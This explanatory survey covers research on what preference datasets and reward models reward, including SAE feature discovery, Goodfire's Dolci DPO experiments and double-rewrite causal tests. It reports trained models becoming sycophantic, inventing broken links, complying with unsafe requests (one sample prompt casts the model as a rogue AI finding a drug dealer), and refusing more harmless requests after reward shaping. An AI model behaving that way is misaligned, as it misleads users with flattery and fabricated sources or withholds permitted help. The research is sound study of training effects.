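All these estimates are observational, including the within-model ones. Controlling for model strength doesn't account for a model's tendency to format an answer better when the content is also better, and the sycophancy estimates may have a similar problem. A participant who is already pleased with an answer may write warmer messages, and the model may respond with more praise. Sycophancy would then be correlated with winning even if the praise had no effect on the vote.

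## Finding the concepts in seven preference datasets

HUMAINE and the French study mostly measured features chosen in advance, so they could easily miss a preference that nobody had thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025, describes a tool that identifies features from the answers themselves.

They applied it to seven datasets:

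- Arena's votes
- Community Alignment, in which people compare four answers from one model
- PRISM, which covers 21 models and contentious topics such as abortion
- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of votes on helpfulness and harmlessness
- Reddit comments, ranked by upvotes
- PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety
- the preference data behind Tülu 3

The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding, because people might vote based on correctness, which the researchers' method is unlikely to detect. The results therefore show what people like in advice and conversation, but not whether they reward correct answers.

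### From pairs of answers to named features

The tool converts each answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The resulting numbers reflect how the answers differ, but individually they have no obvious meaning. A small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) re-expresses them as 32 features, only about four of which are active for a typical pair. Because the SAE learns to reconstruct the difference from those few active features, each feature has to capture something that distinguishes the answers in many pairs. A feature's value is positive when answer A shows more of it and negative when answer B does.

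Next, GPT-5 names each feature by reading five pairs with high values for it and writing a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer in each fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description if these judgements have a statistically significant correlation with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features in an average dataset passed. The test is lenient, because with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average was 0.33. The descriptions are therefore rough labels, and the researchers advise reading some of the pairs before relying on a label.

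The votes come in only at the third step, a separate logistic regression for each feature:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. The researchers convert β into a gap in win rate, which is the predicted chance that A wins when A shows more of the feature, minus the chance that A wins when B does. Because one answer wins and the other loses, if the answer with more of the feature wins w% of the time, the gap is w − (100 − w) points. A gap of +20 means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time against another of the same length.

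These regressions control only for length. If two features tend to occur together, each gets credit for the overlap, as it would in a ranking by simple correlation. The regressions also don't control for which model wrote each answer, and in the French data that accounted for more than half of the association between bold text and winning.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the features that vary between the answers in a pair, from its expressed preferences, which are the features that predict the votes. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, for example, we can't tell from the votes whether people like politeness.

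PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start a conversation about values, but the two datasets measure different things. PRISM's answers come from many models and differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", and those answers differ in content, for example by recommending luxury or budget travel. A developer can check for such differences before paying for votes.

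Differences between models could explain some of the results on Arena and PRISM, but not those on Community Alignment, where a single model wrote all the answers.

### How much of the voting the features predict

The researchers compared their features with a reward model trained on the same votes. They used a measure called AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that A won than to one that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, but the averages hide large differences:

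| Dataset | AUC of the features | AUC of the reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

A few nameable features predict votes on Arena almost as well as a reward model that reads the full text, but on HH-RLHF they miss most of what is predictable. About half of the reward model's advantage on HH-RLHF disappears when embeddings replace the text, before the SAE is applied, so the HH-RLHF list could easily be missing an important preference.

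Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose an answer. In 60% of cases, the stated reason matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is evidence that the features correspond to things people notice, but weaker evidence about why they chose an answer. A match required only the same topic, not the same direction, and people can be wrong about their own reasons, as the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment were.

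In checks added in 2026, two more SAEs, one with a different random starting point and one that used another company's embeddings, found similar features in HH-RLHF. The features are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in one training run.

### What the votes favoured

| Dataset | Feature | Gap in win rate (points) | Approximate win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 | 60% |
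| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 35% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 43% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 26% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 33% |

Arena's voters penalised refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators penalised answers that complied with violent or illegal requests. The datasets also conflict on humour. Flippant jokes were associated with winning on Reddit and Arena but with losing on HH-RLHF. Developers often train a model on a mixture of several datasets, which gives the model contradictory signals.

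People also disagree within a dataset. Prose was the least popular feature in Community Alignment, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. Training every answer towards lists would please most of these annotators but make the answers worse for this minority. Allowing this one preference to vary between people improved predictions slightly, raising AUC by up to about one point after 16 conversations per person.

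### How a correct association can teach the wrong lesson

Community Alignment's annotators seem to have rejected answers that brought up sustainability because those answers were off topic. Movva and colleagues found this explanation by reading the pairs. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer began by insisting that sustainability should come first. Another wanted help building a first website and got advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. This explanation is simpler than concluding that the annotators don't care about the environment, which would be surprising, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

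Other features in the same dataset fit this explanation. Answers that emphasised community ties, technology or finance also did worse, by 20, 19 and 14 points respectively. Asking one model for answers with diverse values probably produced many that forced a theme into an ordinary request. Annotators' values may still play some part, because the penalty for sustainability varied with their politics and country.

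A reward model trained on these votes could learn to give lower scores to answers that raise something the user didn't ask about, or to any answer that mentions sustainability. If sustainability is off topic in every pair where it appears, both rules pick the same winner each time, and more votes of the same kind would not separate them. But when somebody asks how to reduce their home's carbon emissions, the second rule would penalise the most useful answers, even though the association it came from was real and correctly measured.

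The tool can't separate these rules either, because it analyses the answers without the prompts. When the researchers included the prompts, predictions hardly improved on average. But rare cases barely affect an average, and a dataset may contain very few questions to which sustainability is relevant. Collecting votes on such questions before training would address this. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn the wrong lesson, but they do not report one that did.

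The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. Annotators may have been right to reject answers that dodged questions the model could have answered, but a model that learns to avoid expressing any doubt will also sound certain when it doesn't know the answer.

Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that any of their features causally affects people's choices. They add that "features need not be causal in order for models to learn them". A developer can therefore treat an association as a warning about what a model might learn from training, but the association alone doesn't justify training a model to show more of a feature.

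### Reversing a thousand votes

The researchers used the refusal feature to change what a reward model learned from Arena. In the pairs with the strongest values for this feature, one answer typically refused an unsafe request and the other complied. The researchers swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs, trained a reward model on the altered votes, and tested it on RewardBench 2, where it has to pick the best of four answers.

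With the original votes, the reward model chose correctly on 8.9% of the safety questions. Chance is 25%, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. With 1,000 votes reversed, it scored 46.2%. Its accuracy on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error. Since the researchers changed the labels themselves, this is causal evidence that a small group of votes strongly affected what the model rewarded, but it doesn't explain why people voted as they did.

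Movva and colleagues describe this as cleaning the data, but the original labels accurately recorded what people chose. They read both answers and preferred the one that complied. Reversing their votes overrules them, and the reasons for doing so have to come from outside the data. There are often good reasons, because an unsafe answer can harm people other than the user who asked for it. Other cases are debatable, such as the paper's example of a request for a fictional interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. A reader of horror stories could reasonably prefer the answer that complied.

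The improved reward model still chose wrongly on more than half of the safety questions. The experiment also did not include training a chatbot with the reward model. Such a chatbot might become safer, but it might also start refusing harmless requests.

Reversing the same 1,000 votes also changed Arena's rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro after gaining 112 rating points, enough to turn an even match into one it would win 66% of the time. Sixteen of 30 models gained or lost at least 50 points. The adjusted ranking may be a better guide for a company choosing a model to deploy, but it no longer measures what Arena's voters prefer.

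### What other tools find and miss

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of HH-RLHF, used a fixed list of 23 features. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of the dataset on these features, and a regression on the results correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out votes. A reward model with 52 billion parameters predicted about 72%. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chance of winning.

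Movva and colleagues list no HH-RLHF feature resembling agreement with the user, probably because their tool doesn't read the prompt, where users reveal their beliefs. A developer who relied on this automatic list would conclude that HH-RLHF poses no risk of sycophancy. The fixed list would have shown that risk, but it could not have turned up something as unexpected as the penalty for sustainability.

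*Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), uses a language model to propose principles, such as "select the more polite output", from individual pairs and their votes. It then merges duplicates and keeps the principles that best reproduce the votes. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from each tool on five datasets and found that 43 of the 50 features from their own tool predicted votes, against 28 of 50 from the older one. The older tool missed Arena's preference for unsafe answers but found broader principles, and on PKU-SafeRLHF more of its features remained predictive when both tools' features were in the same regression.

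The two tools can also produce conflicting results. Findeis and colleagues found that the answer with a numbered list won in 72% of the PRISM pairs to which that principle applied. In the newer analysis, PRISM answers without lists came out five points ahead. One likely reason is that answers with lists tend to be longer, and only the newer analysis holds length constant. Findeis and colleagues warn that several sets of principles may explain the same votes equally well, and say they have not shown that annotators used any of them.

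A reward model may also learn something different from what voters reward. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to Scale AI's ranking, measured how features of a text affected a reward model's scores before and after training on HH-RLHF. It calls each feature's effect its "feature imprint". With other features equal, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. After training, the model still gave a higher score to the answer that people had rejected in 26% of pairs.

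Which concepts matter also depends on the evaluator. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) found that accuracy and factuality ranked among the top concepts for GPT-4o as a judge but had no weight in human votes, which came largely from Reddit. They suggest that people reward answers that sound expert because they can't check the content. The zero weight may understate how much accuracy matters to people, since the regression sets weak weights to exactly zero and could have attributed accuracy's effect to a related concept such as expertise.

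Calderon and colleagues also tested whether telling a model what a judge prefers makes the judge choose that model's answers more often. They told GPT-4o mini to consider the four concepts that mattered most to Gemini 1.5 Pro when writing its answers. Gemini preferred these answers to ordinary ones 86% of the time, counting ties as half. Four randomly chosen concepts raised the figure to only 65%. This is good evidence that the concepts affect the judge's approval, at least as a group, but the test did not measure whether the answers were better.

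In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied the same SAE design to three newer judges: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three favoured answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty. On Reddit questions about law and academic life, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human voters only about 30% of the time. A developer who replaces human voters with a model may therefore train towards preferences that differ from people's.

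Wedgwood and colleagues also found a trade-off between prediction and explanation. Features from a network trained on the judges' decisions predicted better, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84 against 0.61 to 0.66 for the SAE. But at most 6 of the network's 32 features had a description that passed the test, compared with 18 for the SAE.

Another response is to ask the person who made the choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a system that shows people what it has inferred from their choices and lets them correct any mistakes. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 participants each, these corrections improved predictions of later choices.

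More recent work uses such lists to decide what to change in training. For example, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) looks for the parts of a dataset where votes most strongly favour or penalise a concept.

Named criteria may not capture everything people like. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models trained directly on texts and human judgements with models that saw only scores on named criteria. Their 42 tasks ranged from predicting which jokes get upvotes to predicting which papers win prizes. To allow for criteria their search had missed, they used the rate at which the last round still found new ones to estimate how many remained. Named criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in fields such as law and journalism, but as little as 61% in others, with the largest gaps in peer review and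 creative writing.

Spangher and colleagues also found that the more weight a preference model gave to the named criteria, the less it captured of the preferences they left out, but the reverse did not happen. A developer who trains a model to write stories with every listed feature could therefore lose some of what made readers like the winning stories.

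## Predicting and changing what a preference dataset teaches: the Dolci experiments

A list of concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones is also a prediction of what a model trained on those answers will do more often. *Anatomy of Post-Training* tests these predictions by training the models and measuring what changed.

The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Goodfire's post about the same experiments, *Predictive Data Debugging*, lists all the researchers and says the company is building the method into its product, Silico. One of the main authors, Leon Bergen, is also an associate professor at UC San Diego, according to Ai2 (2026).

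The research institute Ai2 created the Dolci dataset for its Olmo 3 models. Dolci contains 259,922 preference pairs. Ai2 assembled them largely with heuristics and AI judges, so people did not choose most of the winning answers.

Most of the experiments use Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained it on example answers, then used DPO to train it on Dolci's pairs. Comparing the model before and after DPO shows what the pairs taught it.

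### How a reward raises several concepts at once

The DPO formula given earlier is a rearrangement of this one, which describes the ideal result of both RLHF and DPO:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π* is the ideal trained model and π₀ is the starting model (π_ref in the earlier formula). The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

If the reward is a sum of parts, one for each concept, the exponential turns the sum into a product:

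exp((r₁ + r₂) / β) = exp(r₁ / β) × exp(r₂ / β)

Suppose β is 1, a correct answer earns 2 points and bold text earns 1 point. The starting model is correct half the time and, independently, uses bold half the time. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e², or about 7.4, and the odds of bold by e, or about 2.7. The trained model is correct 88% of the time and uses bold 73% of the time. Bold becomes more common because it earned reward, whether or not the developer wanted more of it.

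### Reward shaping and three alternatives

Reward shaping subtracts an unwanted concept from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

The score s measures how strongly an answer shows the concept, and λ sets how much to subtract. In the example, if bold text has a score of 1 and λ is 1, bold no longer adds any points. The trained model is still correct 88% of the time but uses bold only half of the time, as it did before training. A negative λ amplifies the concept instead, so with λ at −1, bold adds 2 points and the model uses it 88% of the time.

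DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so the researchers add a term to its loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(βΔ + λ(s_winner − s_loser))

Δ measures how much training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's. If the winner contains more bold text, the extra term already accounts for part of its win, so the pair changes the model less. Each pair's effect on the model is scaled by 1 minus the sigmoid in the formula. At the start of training, when Δ is 0, an extra term of 1 reduces this factor from 0.50 to 0.27, and an extra term of −1 raises it to 0.73.

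The researchers usually calculate s from the model's internal numbers. They average these numbers over answers that show the concept, do the same for answers that don't, and measure how far a new answer lies in the direction from the second average to the first.

They also tried three other methods:

- Data filtering removes the pairs, or the words within them, in which the unwanted concept seems to explain the win.
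- Steering adds the concept to the model's internal numbers during training, so that the model can produce the winning answers without learning the concept itself.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction, which developers later leave out.

To test the methods, the researchers planted habits in the training data. In one case they rewrote about 5% of it to mention goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. The methods reduced this and other planted habits, although filtering out individual words worked less well for broad traits such as formality. The researchers already knew which habit to remove and had built a detector for it, whereas a developer with a new dataset has to find the habit first.

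The formula also assumes that the concepts are independent. Suppose the starting model uses bold in 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and only correctness earns a reward. Training still raises the use of bold from 50% to 73%, because correct answers tend to contain it. Subtracting 1 point for bold brings its use back to 50% but also lowers correctness from 88% to 81%.

### Forecasts that matched what the model learned

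The tool Movva and colleagues used analyses text embeddings, while Goodfire's applies an SAE to the internal activations of the model about to be trained, so the forecast uses concepts this model already represents. The researchers sorted the SAE's roughly 65,000 features into 814 clusters of features that tend to be active together.

The researchers made two kinds of forecast. For the first, they started with a concept and looked for parts of the dataset where winning answers showed it more than losing ones did. To find those parts, they grouped pairs by what the two answers contained, ignoring which had won so that the preference would not be built into the groups. For the second, they started with a type of prompt, such as physics questions, and looked for concepts that appeared unusually often in the winning answers.

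The researchers then had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after DPO, and compared the change in each concept with the forecasts. R-squared was 0.9 for the forecasts that started from a concept and 0.58 for the prompt-specific ones (correlations of about 0.95 and 0.76). Prompt-specific changes are harder to predict partly because a type of prompt often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs.

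The forecasts can be accurate even for a concept that is only correlated with winning answers, because DPO trains the model on the correlation itself. The tool therefore predicts what a model will learn, but not whether the winning answers were actually better or whether learning from them will improve the model's own answers.

The high R-squared also has a limited scope, because the test prompts came from Dolci and the researchers measured the changes with the same features they had used for the forecasts. Users' questions may differ from Dolci's, and a reader would not always notice a change in a feature. Goodfire argues that its tool has an advantage over asking a language model to read the dataset, because the language model would have to guess what training will teach. This is plausible, but the company reports no comparison of the two methods.

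### Fewer refusals of every kind

The forecasts indicated that Dolci would teach models to comply with unsafe requests, and it did. In one pair, the prompt casts the model as a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and asks it to find a drug dealer. The preferred answer plays along, while the rejected one refuses.

The researchers tested this on four models, training three on Dolci and the largest on the 337,000 pairs used for Tülu 3. In each cell below, the first figure is the average rate of harmful responses on safety tests, and the second is the share of harmless requests the model answered.

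| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100.0% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

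DPO made all four models more likely to give harmful responses. It also nearly eliminated their refusals of harmless requests and raised their average accuracy on 17 reasoning tests by 3 to 12 percentage points. Whether refusing less often was an improvement therefore depended on the request. If a diagnostic tool reported only that winning answers are less often refusals, a developer couldn't tell which effect to expect, which is why prompt-specific forecasts are made as well.

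Reward shaping, with the sign set to amplify refusals, produced the fewest harmful responses. *Anatomy of Post-Training* presents it as the most consistent method, and Goodfire says that debugging the data improves both safety and performance. Accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary DPO. But all four models refused more harmless requests after reward shaping than after ordinary DPO, and three refused more than they had before DPO.

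The evidence that filtering improves both is stronger. The researchers dropped the 5% of pairs in which the losing answer looked most like a refusal compared with the winner. All four models then answered more harmless requests than before DPO, and none gave more harmful responses. Reward shaping might achieve a similar balance with a smaller λ. For the two smaller models, the table shows the best of several settings, which the researchers chose using the same tests, so their results on new requests could be somewhat worse.

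Steering worked less well at first. On the 70B model, steering the winning answers produced harmful responses 17.9% of the time, barely less than the 19.7% with ordinary DPO. Steering the losing answers instead, many of which were refusals, reduced the rate to 8.8%. The researchers think steering the winning answers failed because it opposed what the pairs were teaching, and training compensated for it.

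The problem also occurs outside Dolci. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that DPO taught an earlier Ai2 model, OLMo 2 7B, to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Retraining without the pairs that Goodfire's detector had flagged significantly reduced this compliance.

### Changing one formatting habit changes the others

DPO on Dolci also made Llama's answers more heavily formatted. The researchers tried to suppress bold text, emoji, horizontal lines, tables and em dashes, one at a time. Software can count all five, so this experiment didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

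Most of the interventions reduced the other habits as well as the one they targeted. This helps a developer who wants plainer answers overall, but one who wants to remove emoji and keep tables could lose both. Reward shaping and filtering out individual words were the best at returning formatting to its level before DPO, generally with little loss of accuracy.

The likely reason is that a detector for one habit often responds to formatting in general. SAE features were more selective but removed less of the targeted habit, because an SAE tends to split a broad concept such as style into narrower ones. For example, an SAE may have separate features for bold in ordinary text and bold in mathematical documents, so suppressing one leaves the other. The developer has to choose between a broad detector that removes too much and a narrow one that misses some of the target.

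Another experiment suggests that style accounts for much of what preference training teaches. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, kept two Gemma 2 models from Google unchanged and trained a small add-on that could only turn SAE features up or down. They trained it on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, then disabled its adjustments to one category of features at a time:

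| Adjustments disabled | Training loss, 2B model | Training loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Honesty, safety and ethics | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style and formatting | 5.12 | 3.21 |

A higher loss means the model is worse at favouring the winning answers. Disabling the style adjustments raised the loss far more than disabling those related to honesty, safety and ethics, and also partly restored the quality of the text. This is causal evidence about how the add-on worked, but ordinary training may work differently. The add-on reduced the 9B model's score on a mathematics test from 76% to zero, whereas a version given full preference training scored 78%. The style category also includes punctuation, which does more than make an answer look attractive.

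### Four habits that appear only with certain prompts

The prompt-specific forecasts turned up behaviours that few developers would think to test for. The researchers measured four of them in Llama on 100 prompts each, and then tried to prevent them:

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best intervention | Share of the rise undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links on sensitive topics (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
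| Praise for the user's physics question (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |
| Content of an odd kind of fan fiction (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |
| Naming the benchmark that a description refers to | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |

Only the fall in invented links was statistically significant, and it reversed less than a sixth of the increase. The praise score fell by a larger share, but that could have been due to chance.

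The links are a clear case of approval without quality. One Dolci prompt asks for resources on combating stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in health care. The winning answer supplies web addresses, while the losing answer only names organisations and groups. After DPO, the model wrote about four broken links per answer. Goodfire says the model had learned "the appearance of helpfulness". The most effective intervention removed 9,732 pairs whose winning answers contained links, but the model still produced 354 broken links, probably because links go together with other features of thorough-looking answers, which the remaining pairs still rewarded.

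The physics pairs show how training can reward praise by accident. In one, a user complains that nobody has properly explained what a photon is. The winning answer calls the user's concern "profoundly valid" and promises a clear definition. The losing answer gives a short definition and then describes itself as accurate, concise and authoritative. An evaluator could prefer the winner for its explanation alone, but DPO raises the probability of the whole answer, including the praise. The trained model later praised questions the researchers had filled with nonsense equations.

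In the benchmark pairs, users asked which dataset would suit a research idea. A typical rejected response gives only the dataset's name, while the preferred one also justifies the choice. The justification improves the answer, but training on these pairs may also teach the model to recognise benchmarks, which the researchers worry will make it harder to evaluate.

The fan fiction is about characters who relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The winning answers contain the scene and the losing answers are refusals. Goodfire calls this cluster "very unwelcome", and some of the prompts ask for descriptions of naked characters. Still, someone who asks for a silly story might reasonably prefer it to a refusal. Developers can learn from the forecast that the model will write such stories, and then have to decide whether that is acceptable.

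Filtering hardly affected the fan fiction. Removing the whole cluster of prompts, about 0.3% of Dolci, left the score slightly higher than ordinary DPO did. The researchers found a much larger group of similar stories in the example answers used to train the model before DPO. They suggest that the model had already learned to write such stories, and that DPO strengthened this tendency through related pairs that the filter did not remove.

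### Flattery, playfulness and poetry

Goodfire expected DPO on Dolci to make the model more sycophantic in general. The model already scored high on 15 sycophancy tests before DPO, and its average score changed only slightly afterwards. The average did not show the increase on physics questions, so a developer who relied on the general tests would have missed it.

Reward shaping brought general sycophancy back to about its level before DPO, but not below it. A larger λ reduced accuracy without reducing sycophancy any further. The researchers found few clearly sycophantic answers in Dolci outside the physics cluster, which matters because the extra term in the formula depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. If both answers are equally sycophantic, the term is zero whatever the value of λ, and training on the pair can't make the model less sycophantic.

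Playfulness was much easier to change. The researchers used reward shaping to amplify it across all of Dolci, and had Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, rate how playful the answers were. The ratings rose with the strength of the shaping, but accuracy on the 17 reasoning tests fell from its starting point of 43.1%:

| Strength of shaping | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
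| Change in accuracy (points) | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −3.3 | −6.9 | −10.7 |

At a strength of 32, accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 25.5% to almost zero. The researchers warn that a model can still get a high playfulness rating at this strength when its text has broken down, so they also had the judge record whether the answers were coherent. A developer who looked only at the playfulness rating might choose a setting that ruins the model. The ratings also don't show whether users would want a playful answer, especially to test prompts like the one from someone who has just forgotten their partner's birthday.

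Amplifying a poetic tone reduced accuracy much less. The researchers applied the shaping only to the roughly 6,400 pairs, or 2.4% of Dolci, in which the preferred answer was creative writing. Accuracy stayed between 0.9 points below and 0.3 points above ordinary DPO, even at a strength of 64. The model wrote more metaphorical stories and poems, while its other answers hardly changed. On a creative-writing test, one version scored 40 rating points higher than the model trained with ordinary DPO, which gives it an expected win rate of 56% against that model. A language model judged the test, so human readers may not share its preference.

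The researchers think the drawbacks were small because they limited the shaping to creative writing. That is sensible, but the two experiments differed in the trait as well as in the number of pairs affected. Amplifying playfulness only in casual conversation, or a poetic tone across the whole dataset, would show how much the restriction reduced the drawbacks.

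## Changing one behaviour at a time to test for cause

The Dolci forecasts predicted what a model would learn from preference pairs, but not whether a behaviour had caused answers to be preferred or had only appeared alongside whatever did. To find out, a researcher can add or remove the behaviour in an answer, keep everything else the same, and have the same evaluator score both versions. Zhang and colleagues did this with bold text, which they removed from 200 answers. Software can remove bold by deleting a few symbols, but changing tone, jargon or flattery means rewriting the text, which researchers now usually have a language model do.

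### The average effect of a behaviour

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, write the effect of a behaviour on a reward model's score R as

average effect = E[R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)]

Here x is a prompt, y₁ is an answer that shows the behaviour, y₀ is the same answer without it, and E is the average over many prompts. Real data contain only one of the two versions. An analyst who works from existing answers has to calculate this instead:

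E[R, answers with the behaviour] − E[R, answers without it]

That difference includes the effect of everything else that distinguishes the two groups. For example, if angry reviews contain more typos than happy ones, the penalty for typos will look like a penalty for anger.

The effect can also depend on the original answer. Removing a summary from a long report may lower its score a lot, while adding one to a two-line reply may not change its score. Reber and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect separately for answers that already had the behaviour and answers that didn't. A developer who plans to train a model to show more of a behaviour needs the estimate for answers that lack it.

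### Why one rewrite is not enough

Language models change more than they are supposed to. GPT-4o, for instance, corrects typos even when its instructions are to change one thing and nothing else. Reber and colleagues used this to build a test with a known answer. They added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel, and then estimated how beginning with a vowel affects a reward model's score. The true effect should be close to zero. One review gave these scores:

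| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because GPT-4o has removed the typos from both. RATE is based on this double rewrite. As the researchers added more typos across the whole set of reviews, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the estimates from single rewrites and from existing answers became increasingly wrong. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

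The errors cancel under two assumptions. The editor's side effects must be the same, on average, whether it adds the behaviour or removes it. They must also change the score by the same amount whether or not the behaviour is present. Fixing typos probably meets both conditions. Changing length is less likely to, because an editor may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. The two rewrites would then differ in content as well as length, and a third rewrite wouldn't fix this.

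On several leading reward models, the double rewrite showed much smaller effects of length than comparisons of existing answers had suggested. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the supposed bias towards long answers may come from how people measured it. One of these models had been built to correct such biases in another. By the new estimate, it improved on that model less than it had seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

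### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) showed double-rewritten pairs to people as well as to models. They tested five behaviours: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each behaviour, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models.

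The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed least on lists, at about 15%, and most on jargon and vagueness, at more than 50%. On average, the amount of a behaviour correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and at −0.12 with people's choices.

The reward models' training data help explain the result for jargon. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. But in the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, people liked jargon less than the training votes suggested. Jargon in the training pairs probably came with other things people wanted, such as expertise, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself.

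Disagreement between reward models and people is harder to interpret for flattery, because people chose the flattering version about half the time. If they had no clear preference within each pair, the majority choice of three people is close to random, and no model could agree with it much more than half the time. The 40.6% disagreement on flattery is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the reward models, which chose flattery slightly less often than people did. The evidence is clearer for general-purpose language models acting as judges, which chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

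Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which they had added one of the behaviours to the losing answer. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. They call these rises overcorrection, which is correct if the goal is to match people's choices. But if flattery makes answers worse, a reward model that penalises it more than people do may be the better guide to quality.

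### Testing an explanation in both directions

The five behaviours in that study came from a list drawn up in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a language model to propose behaviours itself. The model reads two answers and their ranking by a reward model, then suggests behaviours that might explain the ranking, such as "restates the original equation before solving it". An editor adds each behaviour to the losing answer and removes it from the winning one. A suggestion passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers then used DPO to train the language model towards suggestions that had passed.

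For one reward model, FsfairX, suggestions from the best explainer, which had been trained on the results of thousands of edits, passed in both directions 48.4% of the time. Suggestions from GPT-4o, which did not have that training, passed 35.6% of the time. A plausible explanation from a language model is therefore more likely than not to fail, even after such training.

He and colleagues compare each original with a single rewrite, so the typo problem could return. Requiring success in both directions offers some protection. An editor that tidies every answer would raise the score both when it added the behaviour and when it removed it, so a false suggestion would pass only the first test. The requirement doesn't help if the editor makes a different unwanted change each time.

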